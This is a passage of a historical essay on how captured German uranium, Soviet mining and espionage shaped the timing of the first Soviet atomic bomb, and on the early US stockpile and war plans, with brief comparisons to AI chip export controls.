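In 1944 Beria persuaded the government to give his secret police, the NKVD, control of the mines, and he put prisoners to work in them. In the spring of 1945 the NKVD counted 430 tons of available ore. If that ore was no richer than the best from the country's first uranium mine, it contained less than 20 tons of oxide.

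After Hiroshima, a new First Chief Directorate ran the Soviet atomic project under Beria's Special Committee. Boris Vannikov, who had managed munitions production during the war, headed the directorate.

### The uranium in the tannery

The Soviet project's first large supply of uranium came from Germany. As the war ended, the British and Americans tried to leave the Soviets as little as possible there. They interned ten leading German nuclear scientists near London, removed materials from areas due to become part of the Soviet zone, and bombed the Auer company's plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, which had made Germany's uranium metal. A Soviet search team nevertheless found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at Oranienburg.

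About 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany in 1945, some in the uniforms of NKVD colonels. Oleynikov thinks research in Moscow must have almost stopped for two months. Two of the physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned from a factory's records that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of uranium to an unknown destination. They had one of its managers arrested. He refused to say where the uranium was, but after a night with military counter-intelligence he named Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and the physicists found nothing in the first nine. In the tenth, they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels in a leather tannery's warehouse.

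In 1946 Kurchatov reported that the searches had brought back 300 tons of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds. Some of Germany's uranium had come from the Belgian Congo, so the Soviets may well have started their project partly with ore from the colony whose output the Trust had bought up.

Uranium oxide is about 85% uranium by weight, so this haul contained at most about 250 tons of uranium. The first research reactor, F-1, held 46 to 50 tons, and the first production reactor held 150. Oleynikov concludes that the captured uranium was enough to start both.

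### Ore from Czechoslovakia, Germany and Central Asia

The Soviet Union needed uranium mines to keep its reactors running and build more of them. The only European mine with a long record of producing uranium was at Jáchymov, in the Czechoslovak part of the Ore Mountains, and the Red Army occupied it in August 1945. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, describes the secret treaty of 23 November, which made the Soviet Union the sole buyer of Czechoslovak uranium, at cost plus a normal profit. The treaty also gave it half the seats on the commission that ran the industry and the right to appoint the technical director. The terms resembled those of the Belgian agreement with Britain and the United States. Zeman thinks Soviet officials may have used that agreement as a model, since their spies kept them well informed about the Manhattan Project.

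Czechoslovakia was expelling its Germans, and the mines were short of workers, so the Soviets sent German prisoners of war. By 1948 the Jáchymov enterprise employed 7,966 people, of whom 3,563 were prisoners of war.

In August 1945 nobody knew that the German side of the same mountains, in Saxony, held the richest uranium deposits in Europe. These deposits soon supplied more uranium than all the other Soviet sources together. The table gives mine production for the Soviet project in tons of uranium.

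| Year | Soviet Union | East Germany | Czechoslovakia | Bulgaria and Poland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 15 | – | – | – | 15 |
| 1946 | 50 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 110 |
| 1947 | 129 | 150 | 49 | 10 | 338 |
| 1948 | 183 | 321 | 103 | 28 | 634 |
| 1949 | 279 | 768 | 147 | 74 | 1,267 |

In 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, Soviet territory supplied only 22% of the project's uranium. By the end of that year, the mines had produced about 2,360 tons in total, more than the 2,200 tons that American analysts had thought in June 1947 the Soviets had in the ground.

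The total cost of the Soviet effort is hard to estimate. Zeman puts the investment in the atomic project at billions of roubles, but prices are a poor measure of cost where the state sets them and prisoners do much of the work. The production reactor stood near Kyshtym, in the southern Urals, in an area with about a dozen labour camps.

### What the German specialists contributed

Oleynikov finds that German scientists did not design the Soviet bomb, and that their most important help for the first test came from a small group that made uranium metal. He rejects both the view some Americans held in the 1950s, that the Soviets owed any success they had to captured German scientists, and the reply from Soviet officials that the Germans had been few and mostly second-rate.

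Its leader was Nikolaus Riehl, the chief scientist of the Auer company. He had moved to a village west of Berlin, hoping that British or American troops would get there first. In May 1945 two Soviet physicists in NKVD uniform asked him to join them for a few days of discussions, and he stayed with the Soviets for ten years. At Elektrostal he and his colleagues converted a disused munitions works into a uranium plant, using equipment taken from their own company. Only 14 German specialists worked there, mainly as advisers, while the plant had nearly 10,000 workers by 1950.

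Their first problem was purity. In November 1946 inspectors found nearly 100 times the permitted amount of boron in the uranium. The cause seems to have been a bad batch of graphite from a Moscow factory, used in the plant's casting moulds. Riehl instead blamed the NKVD, which he said had scraped up dirt along with Auer's uranium oxide from the floor of a shed that had once held boric acid. After the first test, the government made Riehl a Hero of Socialist Labour.

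Many of the other Germans worked on enriching uranium, which the first bomb did not need. Beria told the physicist Manfred von Ardenne that his institute must build the bomb. Von Ardenne feared that if he did, he would never see Germany again, so he offered to work on enrichment instead. The first Soviet gaseous diffusion plant opened in 1948 with 6,200 machines and at first produced nothing. A group that included Gustav Hertz, a German Nobel laureate, helped to repair it, but the plant could still enrich uranium to only 75%, not the 90% its designers wanted. The Soviets first tested a bomb containing enriched uranium in 1951. A heavy-water plant that another German group had designed for Norilsk, in the far north, did not start until 1952 and never worked well.

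German equipment was useful across the whole project. Soviet laboratories depended on captured oscilloscopes, calculators and electronic parts, and the control board at the test site contained 200 relays from a factory that had made V-2 missiles.

### From the first reactor to the test

Despite having less uranium, the Soviets moved from their first reactor to their first production reactor faster than the Americans had. Kurchatov's team started F-1 on 25 December 1946 and the production reactor on 10 June 1948, seventeen and a half months later. The Americans had taken almost 22 months, from their first reactor in December 1942 to the first one at Hanford in September 1944.

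They lost this advantage once the production reactor was running. A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so at its design power of 100 megawatts the Soviet reactor could have made the six kilograms for a Nagasaki-type bomb in about two months. But the Soviets had difficulties with plutonium production, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates satisfactory operation of the reactor only to the autumn of 1948. The workers also had to extract the plutonium from the fuel and turn it into metal. The Soviets took more than 14 months from starting the production reactor to the test, while the Americans had taken less than ten.

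### How much time the shortage cost

Gordin writes that Anglo-American control of uranium significantly hampered the Soviet project. Mellor thinks the shortage stalled it in the first few years after the war, "but not for long". Neither gives a figure for the delay.

Khariton recalled that Kurchatov estimated the uranium captured in Germany had saved the Soviet project one year. Oleynikov estimates that German resources of every kind, including specialists and equipment, saved it up to five years.

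For the uranium alone, a delay of one year fits the mining figures much better. The first two reactors together needed about 200 tons. Mines under Soviet control had produced about 125 tons by the end of 1946 and more than 460 by the end of 1947. The Soviets began processing ore on a large scale only in 1947, so without the captured oxide, F-1 would probably have started that year. The production reactor might have been late too, but hardly by several years. The delay could have been even shorter, because Beria would have had more reason to hurry the ore plants.

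The uranium shortage after Hiroshima probably delayed the Soviets by less than 16 months. Sixteen months passed between Stalin's order of August 1945 and the start of F-1, but Kurchatov's team also needed that time to get pure graphite and learn to make pure uranium metal. From then on, the Soviets moved as fast as the Americans had. With plenty of uranium they might have gone faster, since they had stolen American designs, but they built the production reactor quickly, which suggests that fuel was no longer the main obstacle.

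The Trust was responsible for only part of this delay. The Soviets would have been short of uranium in 1945 even without any American effort, because they had not found or developed enough of their own. The Trust took away their chance to buy ore abroad, above all from the Congo. In 1943 they had ordered uranium on the American market and received about 10 kilograms of metal and 300 kilograms of compounds. Groves let the order through because he thought the Soviets would learn something about the American project from a refusal, and because he hoped to trace the shipment to their laboratory.

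In December 1945 Groves made an exception for a government that disregarded costs, so Gordin is only partly right that he did not allow for what Stalin would sacrifice. Groves's mistake was to think such a case unlikely. Sacrifice also explains less about the first Soviet bomb than about later ones. Most of the early reactor fuel came from German stocks, which the Soviets captured because they had won the war and were lucky in their search. Stalin's willingness to spend without limit and use forced labour mattered more for building the plants and expanding mining, which produced more than eleven times as much uranium in 1949 as in 1946.

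The Trust could delay the Soviets while their only alternatives were poor ore and whatever they could find in Germany. But uranium had been scarce largely because few people wanted it before the bomb. Once the Soviets could not buy it abroad, they had every reason to pay for exploration and mines that no ordinary business would have financed. Export controls on vacuum pumps and other equipment had a similar effect. How long such a denial works, including today's export controls on advanced AI chips, depends on how much of the input the rival needs and how quickly it can develop its own supply. The holder's share of the current market, the figure Groves put first in his letter, is a poor guide to either.

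## Keeping the design secret, and how much time espionage saved

The Americans also tried to stop the Soviets from learning how to build a bomb, but this failed sooner than the effort to keep uranium from them. In October 1945, two months after Stalin ordered an all-out effort, Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Estimates of how much time this and other stolen information saved the Soviets range from none to more than three years.

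### Compartments, vetting and the law

The Manhattan Project protected its secrets mainly by telling workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, puts the wartime atomic workforce in the United States, Britain and Canada at about 200,000. Only a few hundred of them knew enough to tell the Soviets anything of great value.

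Compartmentalization gave little protection against those few hundred. In *Oscar Seborer*, the Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2020) explains that the laboratory applied it to technicians but gave scientific staff wider access. Staff could also leave safes open during working hours if someone with clearance kept watch.

The army did its own vetting, and the FBI had no part in it until 1947. The project had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly, and its security officers were looking for German, Italian and Japanese agents as well as Soviet ones. They did not investigate the British scientists, because the British government had vouched for their loyalty in writing. One of them was Klaus Fuchs. British officials had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports named him as a communist, but they had no way of checking.

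Security officers at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read the mail. They caught no spies there (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*).

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Truman signed on 1 August, tightened secrecy by creating a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power. Such information was secret from the start, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also required the FBI to investigate people who would have access, and it ended most of the wartime exchange of information with Britain and Canada.

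By then the Soviets already had the design. The Joint Committee knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States after mid-1946, but the new law was only part of the reason. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) quotes a 1947 message in which the headquarters of the Soviet security service, later called the KGB, attributed the shortage of atomic information to three of its wartime sources having moved to other jobs.

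### The spies and what they passed

Fuchs, the most important of the spies, was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He approached Soviet intelligence himself after joining the British bomb project in 1941. In 1944 he worked in New York on the theory of gaseous diffusion, as one of three British scientists with access to every part of the work. He moved to Los Alamos that August and stayed until June 1946. Carr calls him nearly unique among the senior researchers because he knew in detail both how to produce the material and how to design the weapon.

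Fuchs passed on the method of implosion and a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions through his courier, the American chemist Harry Gold. In September 1945 he also told Gold how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium, from which Moscow could estimate how many bombs they could have.

An early warning of a leak came in February 1947, when the *New York Times* reported that Bernard Baruch, who had led the American delegation in the United Nations talks on atomic energy, had told Congress that Soviet delegates were using phrases and asking questions that suggested they had inside information. Fuchs was by then at Harwell, the main British atomic laboratory, and still spying. American codebreakers eventually found references to him, under the cover name REST, in Soviet cables from 1944. The FBI and British intelligence identified him in August 1949, the month of the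 first Soviet test, according to the codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950). He confessed in January 1950.

Theodore Hall gave the Soviets a second account of the same bomb. He was 19 and the youngest scientist at Los Alamos when he offered his help in 1944. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits him with describing the implosion bomb and ways to purify plutonium. In old age Hall said he had been thinking of the balance of power. Wellerstein is suspicious of an explanation given fifty years later and thinks ego may have played a large part. But notes copied from KGB files show Hall giving a similar reason in 1944, when he argued that the Soviet Union must not face blackmail at a peace conference. Soviet cables pointed to him too, but he did not confess, Gold could not testify against him because Hall had used a different courier, and the government never charged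 him.

David Greenglass was an army machinist who made moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the plutonium evenly. He had joined the Young Communist League at 16. Because the project was compartmentalised, he learned that he was working on an atomic bomb only from his wife, who had heard it from people working for Soviet intelligence. His sister Ethel and her husband, Julius Rosenberg, helped recruit him. He supplied sketches of the moulds and, in September 1945, a diagram of the whole bomb, and received $850 in total.

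A Soviet official asked Greenglass for the mathematical formula behind the lenses, but he could not give it. When Gold later offered to visit Greenglass again, Gold's Soviet superior said it was not worth the trouble. The Joint Committee therefore ranked Greenglass the least useful of the spies it examined, although he could confirm what Fuchs said. Gold named Greenglass after his own arrest, and the FBI arrested Greenglass in June 1950.

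Unlike the others, George Koval was a Soviet agent before the project began. Soviet intelligence recruited him some time before the war, while he was living in the Soviet Union as an American citizen. In 1944 the US Army made him a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. Ord reports that Koval, probably in 1945, passed on details of the initiator, a small device at the centre of the bomb that releases the first neutrons. The public learned of his spying only in 2007.

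Oscar Seborer, an army technician from a family of communists, stayed hidden even longer. He worked on the circuit that fires all the detonators of an implosion bomb at the same instant. In 1951 he left for Europe with his brother, and they ended up in Moscow. The FBI learned of Seborer's spying in 1954 and 1955, when a lawyer who had been his contact confided in a fellow communist who was an FBI informant. Klehr and Haynes published his name in 2019.

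Nobody knows what Seborer handed over. The lawyer said it was "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but the KGB wrote in 1947 that it had hardly used his group. In 2020 the *New York Times* suggested that he had known more than the other Los Alamos spies and had played a crucial part in the Soviet copy. Carr rejects this, because a technician of his rank would have known a few electronic components well and almost nothing about plutonium, metallurgy or the physics of the explosion. He thinks Seborer's knowledge was roughly as valuable as Greenglass's.

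These men knew little about the Hanford reactors, but two physicists in the Anglo-Canadian project knew more. Alan Nunn May gave the Soviets a written report and small samples of enriched uranium in 1945. A Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Ottawa that autumn exposed him. Bruno Pontecorvo, a reactor specialist, fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950. The Joint Committee suspected that he had been passing reactor data since 1943 but had no proof.

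### How much of this the records can establish

Much of the evidence comes from Venona, the American project that deciphered part of the Soviet cable traffic of 1940 to 1948. The American government released the results in 1995. In the 1990s a Russian journalist, Alexander Vassiliev, filled more than a thousand pages with extracts and summaries from KGB files, and his notes became public in 2009. Both sources show who was spying, and when, more clearly than they show what Soviet engineers did with the material.

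Memoirs by KGB officers are less reliable. Several from the early 1990s mention another Los Alamos spy, called Perseus. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not been publicly exposed. Ord nevertheless credits Perseus with delivering 237 summaries of secret American papers in spring 1943. If the Soviets got those summaries, somebody else must have sent them.

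Soviet intelligence veterans and physicists each had an interest in stressing their own side's contribution to the bomb, so a physicist's praise for a spy carries some weight. Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs, and even suggested giving him a medal. But he was praising the quantity of information Fuchs supplied, and did not say there how much time it had saved.

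### The proof that a bomb works, and the Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed the Soviets, without any help from spies, that an atomic bomb was possible. Before then, any government that paid for a bomb project risked getting nothing for its money. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets the prize. Hiroshima removed most of that risk and settled Beria's doubts about his own spies. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises research by the historian David Holloway, cites a KGB officer's recollection that Beria had suspected their reports were disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on a dead end.

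In the late 1940s many American scientists argued that this had been the only real secret. Wellerstein thinks they were right if secrecy was meant to keep the monopoly forever, because scientists in other countries can study the same laws of nature. But Groves wanted only to make a bomb slower and more expensive for others to build, so the many practical tricks of manufacture were worth hiding.

Groves himself released a great deal of information about the project. Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) describes the official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, which Groves published on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves expected the project's scientists to scatter after the war and talk, so he wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what they would be prosecuted for revealing. Smyth's account covered reactors, plutonium and the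 methods of enrichment, but did not mention implosion.

Groves believed that the technical details mattered most and that the general outline would come out anyway. His critics answered that the outline would save a rival the most time, because it showed which methods had worked. Gordin mostly agrees with the critics. He finds that the Soviets used the Smyth Report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they drafted into the project. Ord thinks the report helped them little, because their spies had already supplied most of its contents.

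Both can be right, because they concern different readers. Kurchatov probably learned little from the Smyth Report, but because it was a published book, he could give it to factory engineers who could not be shown stolen documents. The Soviet government quickly had it translated.

The report may also have revealed one detail by accident. The first printing mentioned that a by-product of fission had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors by absorbing neutrons, an effect called poisoning. The Americans cut the sentence from the next edition. The Russian translators said they worked from that later edition, but they included the deleted sentence word for word, so someone had compared the two. Ord thinks the cut itself alerted the Soviets to the problem.

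### How Kurchatov and Beria used the stolen material

Soviet spies sent thousands of pages. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of the British scientists' report concluding that a bomb was feasible. According to Ord, the Soviets learned in March 1943 that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. Kurchatov wrote to a senior official, Mikhail Pervukhin, that the material allowed his team "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases".

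He could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. Holloway found that he suggested them at meetings and seminars as promising lines of research, and the physicists then did the experiments and calculations themselves. According to The New York Review of Books, he deliberately followed the American route after Hiroshima. Stalin preferred a copy because he thought it was the quickest and safest choice. The Soviet designers first tested a bomb of their own design in September 1951, and it was about twice as powerful as the copy.

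Beria trusted neither his spies nor his scientists, and he could use each to check the other. If a Soviet measurement agreed with the American figure, he had more reason to believe both, and if it didn't, the physicists had to find out which was wrong. Fuchs and Hall both supplied information on the bomb's design, which made it less likely that American counter-intelligence had planted it. The scientists also had reason to be careful, since they feared for their lives if the first test failed.

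All this checking took time. Gordin therefore doubts that the spies saved the project any time, although he agrees that they spared it a lot of uncertainty. Wellerstein also stresses that the Soviets repeated all the work independently. Still, checking an answer is usually quicker than finding one, because a team with a proven design can test it without exploring the alternatives.

### Whether the project was waiting for a design

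A bomb needs both a working design and enough fissile material, such as plutonium, and a country can work on them at the same time. The first test can take place shortly after both are ready. A stolen design therefore brings the test forward only if the country would otherwise have finished its own design after it had enough plutonium. Unlike a stolen copy of an AI model's weights, a stolen bomb design cannot be used until the thief has made the plutonium.

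The Soviets tested their bomb within months of having plutonium metal, which suggests that they had been waiting for plutonium. Without espionage, they might still have had a design of their own by then. Los Alamos took about 27 months from its opening in April 1943 to the Trinity test. The Soviet design bureau received its orders in June 1946, 38 months before the first Soviet test. At the Los Alamos pace, it would have finished a design by September 1948, well before the plutonium was ready. At half that pace, it would have finished in December 1950, and the stolen design would have saved about 16 months. By this rough reckoning, stealing the design saved time only if Soviet designers working alone would have taken at least 40% longer than the Americans.

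They might well have needed that long, because even the exceptional staff at Los Alamos made a serious mistake. The laboratory first planned to use a gun design for plutonium, as it did for uranium. In 1944, tests on the first samples of reactor-made plutonium showed that it gave off stray neutrons, which would have set off the chain reaction too soon. The laboratory then shifted most of its effort to implosion and had a bomb in about a year. Soviet designers without spies could have made the same mistake, and they would not have learned of it from the Smyth Report. If they had discovered it in the autumn of 1948 and needed a year to fix it, they would have had a bomb in the autumn of 1949, only slightly later than they actually did, while a two-year fix would have delayed it to the autumn of 1950.

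The Joint Committee argued in 1951 that stolen information could also have helped the Soviets produce fissile material sooner, by keeping them out of dead ends. The United States had built three kinds of enrichment plant and after the war used almost only gaseous diffusion, so a rival who knew this could skip the other two. But that would mainly have helped with a uranium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. Even the extensive data Fuchs passed on about gaseous diffusion did not prevent the early failure of the first Soviet diffusion plant. Wellerstein concludes that the Soviets had some stolen information on making fissile material but had to work out most of the process themselves.

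The spies provided less detail about reactors, but some of it came early. The German project shows how far a wrong choice could set back reactor work. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, decided that it absorbed too many neutrons, and spent the war trying to get heavy water instead. Kurchatov knew from 1943 that a reactor fuelled with natural uranium could work, but he would have learned this from the Smyth Report in August 1945 anyway. The spies therefore gave him a head start of 29 months, which he had few means to use. When the war in Europe ended, his laboratory was still small and short of uranium, and the Soviet leadership had not yet made the bomb a priority.

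### Estimates of the time saved

Most published estimates of the time saved fall between one and three years. Ord gives one to two years as a common estimate and reports that the historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two. In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists also mentioned estimates of about two years.

| Source | Time saved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee, 1951 | At least 18 months | The Soviets could skip work and mistakes that had cost the Americans time |
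| Holloway, 1994 | About 16 to 40 months (a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without spies) | Soviet physics was strong enough to succeed alone, but not as quickly |
| Rhodes, 1995 | Two years | The Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945 |
| Gordin, 2009 | Possibly none | The Soviets had to check and adapt everything they received |
| Wellerstein, 2015 | No figure | The Soviets repeated the work, and most of the effort went into fissile material |

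The Joint Committee reached its figure by estimating how much the same knowledge would have helped the Americans. It judged that if they had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945, the American programme would have been at least 18 months further on by 1951. The estimate covers the whole programme, including enrichment and later weapons, so it is a less direct guide to the date of the first bomb. The Committee also counted Pontecorvo, who fled a year after the first Soviet test and may not have spied before then.

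Rhodes's estimate that espionage saved the Soviets two years is probably too high. He treats most of the 29 months between March 1943 and August 1945 as time gained, but for much of that period Kurchatov lacked the uranium and the political support to build anything large.

Holloway's estimate deserves more weight because he used Soviet archives and interviewed people from the project. He argues that Soviet physicists had done much of the groundwork for a chain reaction by 1941, and that only a strong scientific community could have made good use of what the spies sent. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, also gives much of the credit to pre-war physics and to the government's power to concentrate resources on one project. The test of the first Soviet-designed bomb in September 1951 fits Holloway's earlier date, but it is weak support because designers who already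 had a working copy were under less pressure to finish their own.

The Soviets took 32 months to get from their first chain reaction to their first test, as the Americans had, which gives another way to check how much time espionage saved. Without spies, the Soviets would have needed about 56 months if espionage saved two years after the first reaction, or about 44 if it saved one. The second figure seems more plausible for a poorer country that already knew from Hiroshima and the Smyth Report what to aim for. Espionage may also have saved some time before the first reactor started, but the project was short of uranium then, so better information alone could not have sped it up much.

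The best single estimate therefore seems to be about one year, although the evidence does not rule out a few months or two years. In June 1951 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, told Parliament that the government could only imagine what the Soviets knew about atomic energy, "because we cannot know" (Hansard, 1951). Historians now know much more about what Soviet spies sent, but not what Soviet scientists would have done without Fuchs and the other spies. With no American design to copy, Beria might have put more people on the design earlier, or Stalin might have accepted a cruder bomb.

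Espionage also does not fully excuse the CIA's forecast. Holloway estimates that even without spies, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb before mid-1953, the date the agency thought most probable.

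## Turning the bomb into a force that could win a war

While American officials were trying to slow the Soviet project, the United States had very few bombs. In 1947 Truman learned that the stockpile held 13, and someone who was present recalled that he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The armed forces had no teams to assemble the bombs, and military planners thought it would take about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union.

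### Bombs, bombers and crews

This table's figures for stockpile, construction and total power come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column is the total power divided by the number of bombs. A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

| Year | Stockpile | Built that year | Total power (megatons) | Average per bomb (kilotons) |
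|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 25 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 | 32 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 35.25 | 80 |
| 1952 | 841 | 644 | 49.95 | 59 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 345 | 72.80 | 62 |

In the first years, the air force could have dropped fewer bombs than even these small numbers. In April 1947 the country probably had parts for seven bombs, but it had not assembled any.

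Figures for aircraft and crews are scarcer. The manufacturers produced a first series of 46 modified B-29s that could carry the bomb, according to a military history page on Fandom, but *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) counts only 22 available in 1947. They belonged to the Strategic Air Command, which the army air forces had set up in March 1946 for long-range bombing. By 1947 it had half the people it was supposed to have. General Curtis LeMay replaced General George Kenney as its commander in October 1948. LeMay dismissed the senior officers and brought in combat veterans, but in 1949 only 44% of the command's aircraft were ready for combat.

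Expanding this force required more fissile material, aircraft and trained people, whereas a developer can copy AI software at almost no cost.

### Why the bombs were not ready for use

To use an atomic bomb, the air force would first have had to obtain it from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1947 controlled the bombs and their assembly. The commission stored the bombs in the United States, so technicians would have had to take them apart, fly the parts to a base overseas and reassemble them there. In 1948 much of the military's cargo fleet was busy supplying Berlin.

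The overseas bases were necessary because a B-29 could attack targets up to about 2,000 miles away and still return, so it could not reach the main Soviet cities from American territory. The larger B-36 could reach any part of the Soviet Union from Alaska, but versions that could carry atomic bombs entered service only towards the end of the monopoly. According to Battle, the available airfields were poor. The area around Cairo and Suez had one runway longer than 7,000 feet, and planners doubted that even this was long enough for a B-29 carrying an atomic bomb. They rated the 6,000-foot runways in Britain as inadequate for the B-29 and marginal for its successor, the B-50.

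All this meant a long delay between the start of a war and the first atomic attack. In 1948 planners expected the delay to last about 15 days. By early 1949 they hoped to drop the first 25 bombs on the ninth day.

### 196 bombs on paper and nine in stock

Within weeks of Japan's surrender, air force planners first worked out how many atomic bombs they wanted. Their study, in the War Department's *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945), began with 66 Soviet cities that contained nearly all the country's aircraft, tank and aluminium production. Fifteen of them had first priority. The planners estimated that most of these fifteen would take three well-placed bombs each to put out of action and a few would take only one or two, for a total of 39. They added ten bombs for enemy bases in the Western Hemisphere and ten for cutting off battlefields, which brought the total to 59.

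They then allowed for failures. If the Soviets shot down 35% of the bombers and about a quarter of the remaining bombs missed, about 48% of all the bombs would be effective. Dividing 59 by 0.48 gave a minimum stock of 123 bombs. The same calculation for all 66 cities gave an "optimum" of 466.

Groves replied on 26 September that these numbers were excessive. He thought the planners were underestimating the area each bomb would damage, and pointed out that Hiroshima had stopped functioning as a city even though the area of total destruction was fairly small. The United States had two bombs at the end of the year.

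A few weeks later the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advised the heads of the armed services, chose 20 Soviet cities as the most worthwhile targets. Valero (2000), in *The American Joint Intelligence Committee and Estimates of the Soviet Union, 1945-1947*, thinks this list was probably the basis for the first atomic war plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes a 1946 joint plan that also targeted 20 cities. If the Soviets attacked an American ally, B-29s would take off from Britain, Italy, India and China and drop 196 atomic bombs. The planners expected to lose up to 35% of the aircraft.

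The stockpile then held nine bombs, less than 5% of the 196 the plan required. By the air force's 1945 estimate, about four would have been effective, enough for one large Soviet city and part of another. The stockpile did not reach 196 until about the time of the first Soviet test, or shortly afterwards.

The planners did not know this because they had no reliable information about the stockpile, and most of them did not get any until the end of 1947. They assumed that a large number of bombs would be available at once. Moscow may have had a better idea of the stockpile's size than they did, because Fuchs had reported on American production of fissile material.

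### From Pincher to Offtackle

The main source for the last of the war plans is Condit's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (1996). The Joint Chiefs were the heads of the army, navy and air force. The table combines Condit's figures with those of Air & Space Forces Magazine and Battle.

| Plan | Year | Atomic bombs | Cities | Stockpile that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
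| First joint plan | 1946 | 196 | 20 | 9 |
| Pincher | 1946 | No detailed target list | – | 9 |
| Broiler | 1947 | 34 in the first attack | 24 | 13 |
| Halfmoon | 1948 | At least 70 | – | 50 |
| Trojan | 1949 | 133 | 70 | 170 |
| Offtackle | 1949 | 292 | 104 or more | 170 |

The Pincher plan dealt with a Soviet invasion of the Middle East and western Europe. The planners credited the Soviet Union with 113 divisions and its allies with 84, against 17 on the Western side. They expected the Red Army to overrun most of the continent, though they hoped to hold on in Italy or Spain. They wanted atomic bombers to offset the Soviet advantage in divisions, but they knew too little about Soviet industry to list targets in detail. An air force general warned that there would not be enough aircraft for all the bases on the planners' charts. The Joint Chiefs used Pincher as a basis for further work but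 never formally approved it.

Broiler, in 1947, was far more specific than Pincher. It openly called for bombing cities with 34 atomic bombs, seven of them on Moscow. If the first attack did not stop Soviet war production, the bombers would repeat it. The planners assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, about eight times the number that existed. Some targets were so far away that B-29 crews would not have had enough fuel to return.

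In 1948 planners also drafted Bushwacker, a plan for a war in 1952. They assumed that the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bomb by then. The Joint Chiefs never considered the plan.

Halfmoon, drawn up during the Berlin crisis, was the first of these plans that the Joint Chiefs approved. Allied troops in Germany would fall back to the Rhine and later leave through French and Italian ports. Bombers would attack from Britain, the Suez area and Okinawa. Battle reports that the planners expected the first 70 atomic bombs to destroy 72% of Soviet oil production, but the stockpile held only 50 bombs in 1948.

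Trojan updated Halfmoon in early 1949, with a detailed target list that assigned eight bombs to Moscow and seven to Leningrad. Battle puts the total at 147 bombs, not 133. By either count, Trojan was the first plan for which the United States had enough bombs, and it came in the last year of the monopoly.

The Offtackle plan was more ambitious. In the first three months, bombers would drop 17,610 tons of ordinary bombs and 292 atomic bombs, almost the whole atomic stockpile of 1950. The planners wanted an 85% chance of completely destroying the main industrial targets. They also hoped, for the first time, to slow the Soviet advance into western Europe, mainly by cutting off fuel and replacement equipment. They gave up the Suez area as a bomber base because American forces could not defend it, and reassigned its aircraft to Britain and north-west Africa. Four bomber groups would be in place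 on the first day and eleven after a year.

The planners still expected to lose western Europe. In February 1949 Eisenhower had asked them to plan to hold the Rhine, or failing that a large bridgehead on the continent, and if neither could be held, to return as soon as possible. They concluded that the available forces were probably too small even for the bridgehead. An invasion on the scale of the Second World War, with 41 American divisions, would have to wait about two years. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan on 8 December 1949, more than three months after the Soviet test.

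Offtackle's planners, like others since Broiler, assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war. In November 1948 Truman had approved a policy paper that ruled out an American attack. So these plans are a better guide to what the bombs could do in a defensive war than to what a surprise attack might have achieved. Such an attack would have avoided some of the delay and perhaps some of the losses, but it would have needed the same bombs, aircraft and bases.

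### What the Harmon committee concluded

In October 1948 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, asked the Joint Chiefs what the planned atomic attack would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the air force. The committee examined the first phase of Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 cities in about 30 days. It was instructed to assume that every bomb would reach its target.

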